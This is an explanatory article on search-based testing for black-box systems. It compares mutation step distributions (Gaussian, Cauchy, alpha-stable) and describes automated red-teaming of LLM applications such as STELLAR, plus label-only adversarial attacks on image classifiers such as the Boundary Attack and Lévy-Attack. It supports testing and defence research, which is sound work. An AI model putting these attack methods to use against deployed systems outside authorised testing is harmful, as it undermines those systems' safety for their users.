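# Search operators for finding failing inputs in black-box systems

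## How does a search for failing inputs work?

Search-based testing is a family of methods for finding inputs that make a system misbehave. A program proposes an input, runs the system on it, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next input. Engineers use these methods on ordinary software, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars. More recently, researchers have applied them to large language models, where the work is often called automated red-teaming.

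The methods suit systems whose internals nobody can analyse. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call a system a black box when its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Size alone usually makes a large neural network a black box in this sense, even if the tester can read every weight. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the tester can only pass in inputs and observe outputs. Search effort is then naturally measured in calls to the system, and the number of calls a search may make is its query budget.

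A failing input is one that causes the system to violate a stated requirement. Finding any such input is called falsification, a less ambitious goal than finding the most likely failure or estimating how often failures happen. A single failing input proves that the system can fail, but a search that finds none only adds some confidence that failures are rare.

### One turn of the loop

In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, including an industrial system from BMW. Their tool, also named STELLAR, represents each request as a list of 13 settings, such as venue type, cuisine, minimum rating and the speaker's politeness. One iteration of its loop runs roughly as follows.

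1. Choose a parent, meaning an input from earlier in the search. Suppose it is a request for an Italian restaurant with a rating of 4.
2. Mutate it. A mutation operator is a rule, usually random, that turns an existing input into a new one. Here it might produce a French bakery with a rating of 4, which a language model then writes out as a spoken request.
3. Query the system with that request and collect the reply.
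4. Judge the output. The judge is whatever test, classifier or model scores an output or decides whether it is a failure. For the car assistant, a language model rates the wording of the reply and a formula compares the recommended venues with the request. The reply fails if either score drops below 0.75 out of 1.
5. Keep the new input as a possible parent, or discard it.

STELLAR also swaps settings between pairs of parents, but the five steps are the core of nearly every method of this type.

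Building such a loop involves three decisions that are easy to confuse. The mutation operator determines which inputs a parent can produce and how likely each one is. STELLAR has one operator for ordered settings, such as the rating, and another for unordered ones, such as the cuisine. The rule for choosing among operators determines how often each is used. STELLAR's rule is fixed, because the type of setting determines the operator, while other searches adjust the mix based on results. The rule for selecting parents determines which inputs are mutated. STELLAR uses small tournaments, drawing a few stored inputs at random and selecting the one with the best score. If a new tool outperforms an old one and differs from it in all three respects, nobody can tell whether the operator caused the improvement.

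With one parent, one child and one operator, most of these decisions disappear:

```
x ← a random input
s ← score(system(x))
while x does not fail and queries remain:
    y ← mutate(x)
    t ← score(system(y))
    if t ≥ s:
        x ← y
        s ← t
return x
```

A higher score means closer to failure, and failing inputs get the highest score. (Many tools instead score safety and minimise it, which is equivalent.) The test `t ≥ s` is elitist selection, in which the child replaces the parent only if it scores at least as well, so the score of the current input never falls. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop under its usual name, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, and also lets a child with an equal score replace its parent. This allows the search to drift across a region where all scores are the same, whereas a strict `>` would keep it at the first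 input it reached there.

### Graded scores and yes-or-no answers

The search depends on what the judge returns. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two planes must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A yes-or-no judge returns the same result for a simulated flight in which the planes pass 600 feet apart and one in which they pass five miles apart. A judge that returns the miss distance distinguishes the two, so the search can continue from the closer encounter. The search landscape consists of the judge's scores over all inputs and the neighbourhoods that the operator creates, and graded scores give it slopes.

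Until a search with yes-or-no feedback finds its first failure, every input scores 0, so `t ≥ s` always holds, every child replaces its parent, and the loop wanders at random. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, reviews a theorem showing that no black-box search can beat random sampling without repeats on a problem called Needle, in which one input out of a set S scores 1 and all others score 0. She describes a black-box search as any algorithm that repeatedly uses the history of inputs and scores to choose a probability distribution, draws the next input from it, and queries that input. The best such search needs (|S| + 1)/2 queries on average in the worst case, or 2^(n−1) + 0.5 for strings of n bits. A mutation loop can do worse because it may return to inputs it has already tried.

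Asking only whether an input fails provides little information when failures are rare. An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. If one input in 10,000 fails, the answer is almost always "no", and the average query yields about 0.0015 bits. Identifying one input among 10,000 takes about 13 bits.

The theorem assumes that the tester has no idea where the failure lies. In practice, testers often have a hunch, and a well-chosen operator can incorporate it. Failures also tend to be near other failures, so a yes-or-no judge can guide the search once it has found its first failure, but not before.

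Testers therefore try to get a graded score. For requirements written in formal logic, the standard measure is robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies the requirement, although Corso and colleagues warn that it can change abruptly and that variables with large numerical values can dominate it. For language models, Sorokin and colleagues found binary verdicts insufficient during the search, so they asked the judge model for a number between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). This worked about as well as a binary verdict for most of the judge models they tried, but DeepSeek-V3's F1 score, which measures agreement with existing labels on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.40.

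When the system itself behaves randomly, a search can also run each input several times. In *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software*, Weiss, Amram and colleagues (2025) looked for bugs that appear only under unlucky timing, so the same input may fail on one run and pass on the next. Their random-search baseline ran each candidate 30 times and scored it by the share of runs that failed. At that rate, 3,000 runs cover only 100 different inputs.

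### The random-sampling baseline

Random sampling needs no operator, parent or score, so it is the natural baseline for other search methods. If a fraction p of inputs fail, N independent samples include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1/10,000 and N = 1,000, the probability is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. A 50% chance takes 6,932 samples, and a 95% chance takes 29,956.

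Suppose that the 10,000 inputs come from four settings with ten values each, that exactly one combination fails, and that the judge returns the number of settings that match it. The elitist loop uses an operator that picks one setting at random and changes it to one of the nine other values. When k settings are wrong, a mutation corrects one of them with probability k/4 × 1/9 = k/36. If all four settings start wrong, the expected waits for the successive corrections are 9, 12, 18 and 36 mutations, or 75 in total. Independent sampling needs 10,000 queries on average, and sampling without repeats needs about 5,000. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the loop will almost certainly find the failing input, while independent sampling has a 9.5% chance.

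As inputs gain more settings, the number of possible inputs quickly outgrows the number of steps a search needs. Doerr, Doerr and Kötzing (2016), in *The Right Mutation Strength for Multi-Valued Decision Variables*, studied inputs with n settings, each with r possible values, and a score that adds up each setting's distance from its target. At each step, their search loop changes each setting with probability 1/n to a different value chosen at random. They proved that the loop needs about e(r − 1)n ln n steps to reach the target when n is large. For 20 settings with ten values each, this formula gives roughly 1,500 steps, while there are 10^20 possible inputs.

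The scores in these examples are about as helpful as scores can be, since each setting contributes separately and every correct change affects the score immediately. Real scores help less, and sometimes not at all. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) compared guided and random search on 18 combinations of application and language model, with two hours per run. Guided search found significantly more failures in most of them. In the safety tests on GPT-OSS-120B, for example, the guided method STELLAR averaged 155 failures per run, against 21 for random sampling. The advantage mostly disappeared on BMW's prototype for controlling car functions. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, random sampling found 32 failures and two guided variants found 31 and 29. Random sampling found few failures in both cases, so the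 rarity of failures alone does not explain when guidance helps. Plausibly, the score for the car controls gave little information about where the remaining failures were.

Failures were also far more common in these applications than one in 10,000. The study measured how many failures each method found in a run, and finding at least one was almost certain. Its results are therefore weak evidence about rare failures, where a graded score matters most in theory.

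Guidance can make a search less effective than random sampling. Weiss and colleagues tested four methods on 17 timing bugs in simulated multithreaded programs. After 500 tests, the mean success probability was 0.17 for random search, 0.24 for a population-based evolutionary search, 0.68 for a method that trained classifiers to predict failing inputs, and 0.04 for their version of simulated annealing, which moves step by step through neighbouring inputs. The annealing method tries 30 points near the current one, then moves away from the average of the points that passed and towards the average of those that failed. If none of the 30 fails, it moves to an arbitrary point nearby. When a bug is rare, the method probably spends long stretches moving without guidance within a small region, while random search samples the whole space.

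### Local optima, and when to leave

Following rising scores can also leave the search stuck before it finds a failure. In the four-setting example, if inputs with three correct settings scored 0 instead, the loop would climb to two correct settings and stay there. Correcting a third setting would lower the score, so elitist selection would reject the child, and the operator cannot correct two settings at once. An input that is not a failure but scores at least as high as everything the operator can easily reach is called a local optimum. *Fast Genetic Algorithms*, by Doerr and colleagues, uses a family of test problems with this shape, called jump functions, in which the search must change exactly the right m bits together to cross a valley of low scores.

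An operator that always changes two settings escapes the trap. From two correct settings, it picks the two wrong ones with probability 1/6 and gives them the right values with probability 1/81, so it succeeds once in 486 tries on average. On the original landscape, however, the same operator almost always gets stuck at three correct settings, because it cannot correct the last one without spoiling another. No operator is best on every landscape, because making some inputs more likely makes others less likely, and on some landscapes the failures are among the less likely inputs.

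Larger changes can help a search escape a local optimum, though how to distribute step lengths is a separate question. The tester can also accept a worse child occasionally, keep several parents, or restart from a fresh random input. Restarting takes few queries when a single run has a decent chance of success. If half of all runs find a failure within 100 queries, cutting each run off at 100 and starting again needs at most 200 queries on average. But the tester seldom knows the right cut-off, and may abandon a promising input too early or use up the budget on one that leads nowhere.

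Once a search has found a failure, mutating the failing input is an easy way to get more failures of much the same kind. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) identifies this tendency to converge on a single failure mode as the main drawback of optimisation-based search. Sorokin and colleagues measured the trade-off between the number and variety of failures in their safety tests of GPT-4o. Plain STELLAR averaged 216 failures per run, while a variant that rewards distance from an archive of earlier finds, and regularly replaces weak inputs with new random ones, averaged 96. But in samples of equal size, the variant's failures covered 74% of the clusters of similar failures that the researchers had identified, against 58% for plain STELLAR. The variant is therefore probably the better choice for a tester who wants a list of things to fix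 rather than a count of failures.

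## How do heavy-tailed and Gaussian steps differ?

Many inputs to a system under test consist of real numbers, such as the speed of a simulated car, its distance from a pedestrian and the moment at which the pedestrian steps out. The usual mutation operator for such inputs adds a random vector to the parent:

```
child = parent + σz
```

Here z contains one random number for each coordinate of the input, and the scale σ makes all steps longer or shorter. Most searches draw the numbers in z from a Gaussian distribution. Others use a heavy-tailed distribution, in which large values are far more likely, in the hope that an occasional long jump will carry the search out of a local optimum.

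The most detailed comparisons of heavy-tailed and Gaussian steps come from optimisation benchmarks, not from searches for failing inputs. In these benchmarks, a program searches for the lowest point of a known mathematical function, so lower scores are better.

### Long steps in one dimension

The best-known heavy-tailed choice is the Cauchy distribution. With scales σ and η, the two densities are:

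```
Gaussian:  f(x) = exp(−x²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))
Cauchy:    f(x) = 1 / (πη(1 + x²/η²))
```

The Gaussian and Cauchy densities are both symmetric with a single peak at zero. Far from zero, the Gaussian density shrinks exponentially in x², while the Cauchy density shrinks only as 1/x². The probability that a Cauchy step exceeds t scale units in either direction is 1 − (2/π) arctan t, or roughly 2/(πt) for large t.

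| Step longer than | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 scale unit | 31.7% | 50% |
| 3 scale units | 0.27% | 20.5% |
| 6 scale units | 2 in a billion | 10.5% |
| 100 scale units | effectively never | 0.64% |

Half of all Cauchy steps exceed one scale unit, but only a third of Gaussian steps do, so a scale unit is not quite equivalent for the two distributions. This difference has little effect on how their tails compare. If the tester shrinks the Cauchy distribution until both have the same median step size, about 7% of Cauchy steps still exceed six Gaussian scale units.

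The Gaussian and Cauchy distributions both belong to the symmetric alpha-stable family. A distribution is stable if the sum of two independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw, apart from its location and scale. The symmetric members have the characteristic function (the Fourier transform of the density) exp(−|γt|^α), where γ is the scale and α, which is greater than 0 and at most 2, controls the tails. The Gaussian has α = 2 and the Cauchy has α = 1. For any α below 2, the probability of a step longer than t falls only in proportion to t^(−α) for large t. Rudolph (1997), in *Local Convergence Rates of Simple Evolutionary Algorithms with Cauchy Mutations*, notes that only exceptional members of the wider stable family have an explicit density, which probably helps to explain why the Cauchy is so popular. The Lévy-Attack on image classifiers draws its steps from the symmetric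 family, and the counterpart for bit strings is to draw the number of flipped bits from a power law.

The sum of k independent Gaussian draws is Gaussian with √k times the scale of one draw, so their average has a smaller scale than a single draw. The sum of k independent Cauchy draws is Cauchy with k times the scale, so averaging them does not reduce the spread. This causes trouble for searches that average several parents.

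Suppose a search has stopped at a local optimum at 0, and the only better inputs lie between 6 and 7 scale units to the right. A Gaussian step lands there about once in a billion tries. A Cauchy step lands there with probability (arctan 7 − arctan 6)/π, or about 0.74%, which is once in 135 tries. The drawback of the heavy tail is small, because very short steps are only a fifth rarer under the Cauchy than under the Gaussian.

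A Gaussian with six times the scale would do even better, landing in the region 3.7% of the time. But it would take very short steps only one-sixth as often, and the tester would have to know in advance how far away the better region was. In one dimension, a tester who does not know the right step length therefore loses little by using the Cauchy as a hedge.

### Why dimension weakens the advantage

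In one dimension, half of all long steps go the right way. With more coordinates, there are many more ways to miss.

Suppose the optimum is at distance R from the parent and a step has length r. The child is closer to the optimum than its parent exactly when the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the optimum exceeds r/(2R). If all directions are equally likely, the share of directions that bring the search closer is as follows.

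| Dimensions | r = R/10 | r = R/2 | r = R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 48% | 42% | 33% |
| 3 | 48% | 38% | 25% |
| 10 | 44% | 23% | 6% |
| 100 | 31% | 0.6% | 5 in 100 million |

Short steps remain useful in 100 dimensions, while a step as long as the distance to the optimum almost never helps. Sanyang, Durrant and Kabán (2016), in *How effective is Cauchy-EDA in high dimensions?*, give a general bound of this kind. In n dimensions, the share of good directions is at most exp(−nr²/(8R²)), so it falls exponentially with the number of dimensions for any fixed ratio of r to R. (The paper prints n² in place of n, but the lemma it relies on gives n, and the exact share for 100 dimensions rules out n².)

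A long jump may only need to land in a better region, not necessarily closer to the optimum, but higher dimension makes that harder too. Suppose the better region is a ball whose radius is half the distance from the parent to the ball's centre. In two dimensions, one in six directions from the parent leads through the ball. In ten dimensions, about 3 in 10,000 do. The step must also have a suitable length.

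Sanyang and colleagues tested the argument on seven benchmark functions with 20 to 1,000 dimensions. They compared Gaussian and Cauchy versions of an estimation of distribution algorithm, which repeatedly fits a distribution to the best half of a population of points and draws a new population from it. Each run was allowed 10,000 evaluations per dimension, and each setting had 25 runs. On the Rosenbrock function, a long curved valley, the Cauchy version did better up to 100 dimensions. At 50 dimensions its average final error was 339, against about 56,600 for the Gaussian version. At 200 dimensions the average error was about 54 billion for the Cauchy version and 231,000 for the Gaussian version. On most of the functions, the Gaussian version became the better one somewhere between 50 and 100 dimensions.

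The researchers also moved the optimum much further away and widened the search range from ±100 to as much as ±10 million. These changes should favour long jumps, but the Cauchy version still made very slow progress.

Their explanation is that Gaussian steps in many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so selecting the best points amounts to selecting the best directions. To check this, they built a version in which every step had the same length and only the direction was random. It beat both the Gaussian and the Cauchy versions on all six functions they tried at 1,000 dimensions. This is good evidence that widely varying lengths waste evaluations in their algorithm. But the algorithm replaces its whole population every round, so a bad long step can distort the next distribution. An elitist search would discard that step, so varying lengths might harm it less.

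### Steps along the axes

The argument about directions assumes that steps are isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. Steps with independent Gaussian coordinates are isotropic, but steps with independent Cauchy coordinates are not.

To draw an isotropic Cauchy step, a program can draw n Gaussian numbers and divide them all by the absolute value of one further Gaussian number. If the divisor is close to zero, the whole vector becomes long without changing direction. For a coordinate-wise Cauchy step, the program draws each coordinate separately, so one coordinate can be enormous while the rest stay ordinary. In ten dimensions, about 6% of coordinate-wise steps have at least one coordinate beyond 100 scale units, and 97% of those steps have only one. Long coordinate-wise steps therefore run almost parallel to an axis.

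Hansen, Gemperle and colleagues (2006), in *When Do Heavy-Tail Distributions Help?*, compared both kinds of Cauchy step with Gaussian steps on the Rastrigin function:

```
f(x) = Σ (xᵢ² − 10 cos(2πxᵢ) + 10)
```

This function is a wide bowl covered in dimples, with a local minimum near every point with whole-number coordinates, at least near the centre. It is also separable, so a search can optimise each coordinate independently. A coordinate-wise Cauchy operator suits it very well. With a scale of 0.01, the neighbouring dimple is about 100 scale units away, and in ten dimensions roughly 6% of steps move a single coordinate at least that far. The other coordinates typically move by about 0.01, so the search keeps most of its progress on them.

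Hansen and colleagues found exceptionally good performance in this case. The difference from Gaussian steps became negligible when they rotated the function so that it was no longer separable, and it was also negligible for isotropic Cauchy steps. Rotation doesn't change the depth of the local minima or the distances between them, so long jumps alone cannot explain the original gain, which depended on jumps along axes that happened to match the function's structure.

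According to Sanyang and colleagues' summary of that work, the experiments used an elitist search with one parent and one child, in up to 20 dimensions. Hansen and colleagues conjectured that heavy tails help global optimisation only if the large changes fall mainly in a low-dimensional subspace that also contains the better optima.

This condition may be less artificial in testing than in mathematics, because engineers choose the coordinates of a test input and usually give each one a meaning. For example, if a pedestrian stepping out one second earlier causes a collision at almost any speed, a jump along the timing axis can find the failure. Favouring the axes has no obvious benefit when the collision requires a particular combination of speed, distance and timing.

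### How a search controls its step length

A search that starts far from an optimum needs long steps at first and short ones later, so most evolution strategies adjust σ as they run. (An evolution strategy is an evolutionary search for real-valued inputs.) The simplest common method is the one-fifth success rule, which lengthens the steps when more than one child in five succeeds and shortens them when fewer do. De Nobel, Kononova and colleagues (2025), in *Abnormal Mutations*, used this version for a search with one parent and one child:

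```
σ ← σ · exp((s − 1/5) / √(n + 1))
```

The value s is 1 if the child scores at least as well as its parent and 0 otherwise. In ten dimensions, a success multiplies σ by 1.27 and a failure multiplies it by 0.94, so one success and four failures cancel out.

The rule works because shorter steps succeed more often on a smooth slope. On a perfectly round bowl, one in five fixed-length steps succeeds when the step length is about 56% of the distance to the optimum in ten dimensions, or about 17% in 100 dimensions. The rule finds roughly this length without using the distance.

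Adapting σ this way requires graded scores. With a yes-or-no judge, every child counts as a success until the search finds a failing input, so in ten dimensions σ would grow about elevenfold every ten queries unless the program capped it.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) controls both the length and the shape of its steps.

1. Draw several children around a central point m, each at m + σAz. The matrix A stretches and rotates the random vector z.
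2. Rank the children by score and move m to a weighted average of the best half.
3. Update A so that steps like the recent successful ones become more likely.
4. Compare the recent path of m with the path that random selection would produce, and adjust σ.

In the last step, a long path means that successive moves of m pointed in similar directions, so the search can afford longer steps. A short path means that the moves cancelled one another, so the steps were too long. The update is:

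```
σ ← σ · exp((c/d) · (path length / expected length − 1))
```

The constants c and d determine how quickly σ reacts. The expected length is that of a standard Gaussian vector, about √n. This calculation fails for heavy-tailed distributions such as the coordinate-wise Cauchy, whose vectors are much longer and have no finite expected length.

The square of a standard Gaussian number averages 1, so the squared length of an n-dimensional Gaussian vector averages n, and its length is close to √n. The spread around √n barely changes as n grows. The square of a Cauchy number has an infinite average, and a Cauchy vector's few largest coordinates account for most of its squared length. The magnitude of a coordinate exceeds a large t with probability about 2/(πt), so the largest of n coordinates is usually of order n, and so is the vector's length. For large n, the length divided by n behaves like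 √(2/π)/|N|, where N is a standard Gaussian number. The median of |N| is 0.6745, so the median length is about 1.18n. De Nobel and colleagues found the same value by simulation.

In 100 dimensions, almost every Gaussian vector has a length between 8 and 12. Coordinate-wise Cauchy vectors have a median length of about 118, and the middle half range from about 69 to 250. Without a correction, CMA-ES would treat an ordinary Cauchy step as about 12 times too long and keep increasing σ. De Nobel and colleagues therefore replaced the expected length with 1.18n in their Cauchy version. Isotropic Cauchy vectors are less of a problem because their median length is about 1.48√n.

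The extra length also slows the final approach to an optimum. Rudolph analysed a one-parent elitist search on the sphere function, which is the sum of the squared coordinates, and assumed the search always used the best σ for its distance from the optimum. The number of iterations needed to reduce the error by a fixed factor grew in proportion to n with Gaussian or isotropic Cauchy steps, and to n² with coordinate-wise Cauchy steps. Gaussian steps were faster than isotropic Cauchy steps by a constant factor. Rudolph suggested the slower convergence might be an advantage on functions with many local optima, since a search that converges quickly can also get trapped quickly.

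### Six distributions on the same benchmarks

De Nobel and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of Gaussian, Cauchy, uniform, Laplace, logistic and double Weibull distributions. The double Weibull has two peaks, one on either side of zero. They drew each coordinate independently and scaled every distribution to a variance of 1 except the Cauchy, which they gave a scale of 1 because it has no finite variance.

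The researchers first tested the one-parent search, with the one-fifth success rule, on 1,000 versions of the sphere function with the optimum in different places. They ran it in 2, 10 and 50 dimensions and recorded how long it took to come within 10⁻⁸ of the best score. Only Cauchy steps made the search noticeably slower. The gap grew with dimension, although the researchers describe it as still relatively small in absolute terms.

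Two further experiments separated the effects of direction and length. The first rescaled every random vector to length 1, so that the distributions differed only in direction. All differences in speed disappeared, even for the Cauchy distribution, whose steps are strongly concentrated near the axes. The second drew each direction uniformly but kept the lengths produced by the original distribution. The original ranking returned, with the Cauchy slowest. Cauchy steps are therefore slower on the sphere function because of their lengths.

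These experiments cannot show that direction is unimportant in general. The sphere function is rotationally symmetric and has only one optimum, so a preference for the axes can help little. Hansen and colleagues found their gain on a function with many optima arranged along the axes, and de Nobel and colleagues did not repeat the two separating experiments on such a function.

They did run the full comparison on BBOB, a standard set of 24 noiseless test functions. They combined each distribution with four evolution strategies and ran each combination once on 100 instances of every function, in six dimensionalities from 2 to 40. The strategies were:

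- the one-parent search with the one-fifth success rule
- a self-adaptive strategy, which keeps a population, averages the best children and lets the step sizes mutate along with the inputs
- standard CMA-ES, which discards the parents after each round
- elitist CMA-ES, which also lets parents compete with their children

The researchers measured performance by the area under a curve that tracks how close the search has come to the optimum. A larger area means the search reached good scores sooner or ended closer to the optimum. The results below compare the Cauchy distribution with the other five in ten dimensions.

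| Strategy | Cauchy over all 24 functions | Functions on which Cauchy was best |
|---|---|---|
| One-parent search | slightly better | separable |
| Self-adaptive strategy | much worse | no group |
| Standard CMA-ES | much worse | multimodal without adequate global structure |
| Elitist CMA-ES | somewhat worse | multimodal without adequate global structure, by about 24% |

The other five distributions performed almost identically within each strategy. With standard CMA-ES, for example, the Gaussian came first, but its area was only about 0.001 larger than the uniform distribution's. The uniform distribution never produces a coordinate beyond 1.73 scale units, and the double Weibull rarely produces one close to zero, but neither property made much difference. A tester using one of these strategies probably has little to gain from tuning the distribution's shape, unless the alternative has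 tails as heavy as the Cauchy's.

Cauchy steps did the most harm in the two strategies that average the best children and do not keep the parents. De Nobel and colleagues suggest that a single extreme value can drag the average far from a good region, and without elitist selection the search can move there. The stability of the Cauchy distribution supports this explanation. If selection had no effect, averaging 12 children would reduce Gaussian noise by a factor of about 3.5 but would not reduce Cauchy noise. Selection removes many of the worst children, so the real effect is milder, but averaging still loses much of its benefit. The one-parent search does no averaging and rejects any child that scores worse, so a bad long step wastes only one evaluation.

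For the one-parent search, Cauchy steps converged more slowly than Gaussian steps but got closer to the optimum on more of the functions. The researchers attribute this mainly to multimodal functions (those with many local optima), such as the two separable functions based on Rastrigin. They also report that Cauchy steps greatly sped up the search on a function with plateaus, where short steps often return the same score as the parent. Plateaus are common in failure searches with coarse judges, so this result may be more relevant to testers than the average over all 24 functions.

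BBOB's scoring also includes error targets as small as 10⁻⁸, so slow convergence near the optimum lowers the score for Cauchy steps. A search for a failing input can stop as soon as it reaches any point in a failing region, so this slowness should matter much less if the region is large.

### Does the Cauchy need separable functions?

The gain of about 24% is hard to reconcile with the 2006 conjecture. It appeared on multimodal functions without adequate global structure, which have many local optima and no overall slope towards the best one. These functions are not separable, so jumps along the original axes have no obvious advantage on them.

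Cauchy steps may win on some functions because those functions lack an overall slope to guide the search. Rotated Rastrigin still has the overall shape of a bowl, and a Gaussian search with fairly long steps can follow that shape past many of the local minima. BBOB places rotated Rastrigin in a separate group, for multimodal functions with adequate global structure, and de Nobel and colleagues do not report a Cauchy win there. Without an overall slope, a search that has settled in the wrong valley can leave it only by a jump.

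CMA-ES multiplies the random vector by the matrix A before adding it to the central point, so an extreme value in one coordinate produces a long step along one column of A rather than along an original axis. Since the search learns A from successful steps, these long steps may follow directions that suit the function. That would fit the conjecture's idea of a useful low-dimensional subspace, except that the algorithm would learn the subspace instead of the tester supplying it. De Nobel and colleagues did not test this explanation.

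A simpler possible explanation is that the Gaussian version had no other way to escape local optima. The experiments ran CMA-ES without the restarts that practitioners often use, and an occasional Cauchy jump may have much the same effect as a restart. Sanyang and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which BIPOP-CMA-ES, a Gaussian version with restarts, beat a Cauchy-based search under all the conditions tested, in up to 40 dimensions. But the two algorithms differed in more than their steps, so that result doesn't settle the question either.

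In the one-parent search, de Nobel and colleagues saw a benefit from Cauchy steps only on separable multimodal functions, which agrees with the 2006 study. Hansen and colleagues' conclusion is therefore well supported for a simple search with fixed axes, but the elitist CMA-ES result makes it doubtful as a general rule. Running the Gaussian version of elitist CMA-ES with restarts on the same functions would show how much of the 24% comes from the heavy tails and how much from having any means of escape.

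## Which steps find failures in classifiers, programs and robots?

Image classifiers have been a popular target for step-by-step failure search. The failing input is usually an adversarial example, an image that differs slightly from one the classifier labels correctly but receives a different label. The search is hard because the image must stay close to the original. Without that requirement, random noise would usually work, since most classifiers mislabel it.

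### Walking along a decision boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's output label. A yes-or-no result cannot guide a search to its first failure, so the attack starts from an input that already fails. It draws random noise until the classifier labels it differently from the original image, then moves towards the original while staying in the failing region. If d is the current distance from the original, one step goes roughly as follows.

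1. Draw a Gaussian number for every pixel value and rescale the whole vector to length δd.
2. Add it to the current image and project the result onto the sphere of radius d around the original. The image has now moved sideways, at the same distance.
3. Query the classifier. If the image still fails, move it towards the original by a small fraction ε of d and query again.
4. Keep the new image if it still fails. Otherwise stay put.

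The tester can compute d without querying the classifier, so the search can use d to rank failing images even though the classifier returns only labels.

The attack also adjusts both step sizes. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of short sideways steps stay in the failing region. The attack shortens δ if far fewer do and lengthens it if half or more do. It adjusts ε in a similar way and stops when ε approaches zero. At the nearest failing point on a flat boundary, every sideways move along the sphere lands on the correctly labelled side, so the walk can't go any further.

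Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with attacks that can read the classifier's gradients. On ResNet-50, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the median squared change per pixel was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for the Boundary Attack, 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for the gradient-based DeepFool attack and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. The researchers did not compare the Gaussian with any other step distribution. They called its success surprising and suggested that a distribution learned from earlier steps might do better.

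Later researchers questioned whether a search should follow the boundary. *Triangle Attack* (2021) tested its label-only attack with an added binary search that pulled the image back to the boundary after each step. The more queries the binary search used, the fewer attacks succeeded within the query budget.

### Replacing the Gaussian

In *Black-Box Decision based Adversarial Attack with Symmetric α-stable Distribution*, Srinivasan, Kuruoglu and colleagues (2019) kept the Boundary Attack's procedure but drew the random numbers from alpha-stable distributions, in which a smaller α means heavier tails. Their Lévy-Attack is the same as the original attack when α = 2.

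They tested the attack on two classifiers of small images. One recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and its developers had trained it to resist adversarial changes. The other, a ResNet, sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The attack received only labels, ran on 1,000 test images from each collection, and took at most 5,000 steps per image.

Srinivasan and colleagues measured the final change to each image in three ways. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Changing one pixel by 1 gives a value of 1 for all three norms. Changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives an L1 norm of 10, an L2 norm of 1 and an L∞ norm of 0.1. The table gives the mean of each norm, and lower values are better. The two collections use different pixel scales.

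| α | MNIST L1 | MNIST L2 | MNIST L∞ | CIFAR-10 L1 | CIFAR-10 L2 | CIFAR-10 L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 11.36 | 1.38 | 0.56 | 895 | 23.72 | 2.92 |
| 1.5 | 9.62 | 1.31 | 0.57 | 859 | 23.15 | 2.99 |
| 1 (Cauchy) | 8.89 | 1.29 | 0.57 | 847 | 23.06 | 2.97 |
| 0.5 | 8.84 | 1.30 | 0.58 | 826 | 22.78 | 2.94 |

The best setting depended on the norm. Judged by the mean, heavy tails did best on L1 and L2 in both datasets, and the Gaussian did slightly better on L∞. On MNIST, α = 0.5 was best for L1 and α = 1 for L2. Some of these differences are too small to rely on, and the paper gives no measure of spread. Some of the rankings also change when judged by the median, with α = 1 best for L1 on MNIST and α = 0.5 best for all three norms on CIFAR-10.

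The largest gain was a 22% reduction in L1 distance on MNIST. But the attack is guided only by L2 distance, and the best setting improved on the Gaussian's L2 distance by only about 7% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. The larger L1 gain is a by-product of how the steps are shaped.

Extra queries explain little of the MNIST result. With α = 0.5 the attack ran for 26% more steps than with the Gaussian before stopping, but with α = 1 it ran for only 3% more and achieved nearly the same L1 norm as with α = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 almost every run reached the 5,000-step limit, so those figures show only how far each version had got by then.

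### Heavy tails without long steps

The Lévy-Attack rescales every random vector to length δd, just as the Boundary Attack does, so its tail parameter changes the direction of the vector, not its length. These results are therefore not evidence for occasional long jumps.

The largest coordinate of a Cauchy vector with 784 coordinates, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, accounts for about 63% of the squared length on average, compared with about 1.5% for a Gaussian vector. After rescaling, a Cauchy step therefore puts most of its change into a few pixels, while a Gaussian step spreads it over the whole image. Isotropic Cauchy steps, which favour no axis, would have become identical to Gaussian steps after rescaling.

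Srinivasan and colleagues expected sparse steps to help only if the decision boundary has some structure aligned with the pixels, and they took their results as indirect support for this. De Nobel and colleagues found that direction made no difference on the sphere function, but this may not hold for a classifier's boundary.

The choice of MNIST classifier may also have favoured sparse steps. Its developers had trained it against attacks that could change every pixel by up to 0.3 (an L∞ limit), which could have left it unusually vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels. Srinivasan and colleagues note that earlier attacks penalising L1 and L2 had already exposed weaknesses in this defence. The CIFAR-10 classifier, for which the paper mentions no such training, showed a smaller gain in L1, about 8%.

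The Lévy-Attack is thus a 2019 result about sparse directions on two small-image classifiers. It says little about whether long steps help.

### Lévy flights through a program's input

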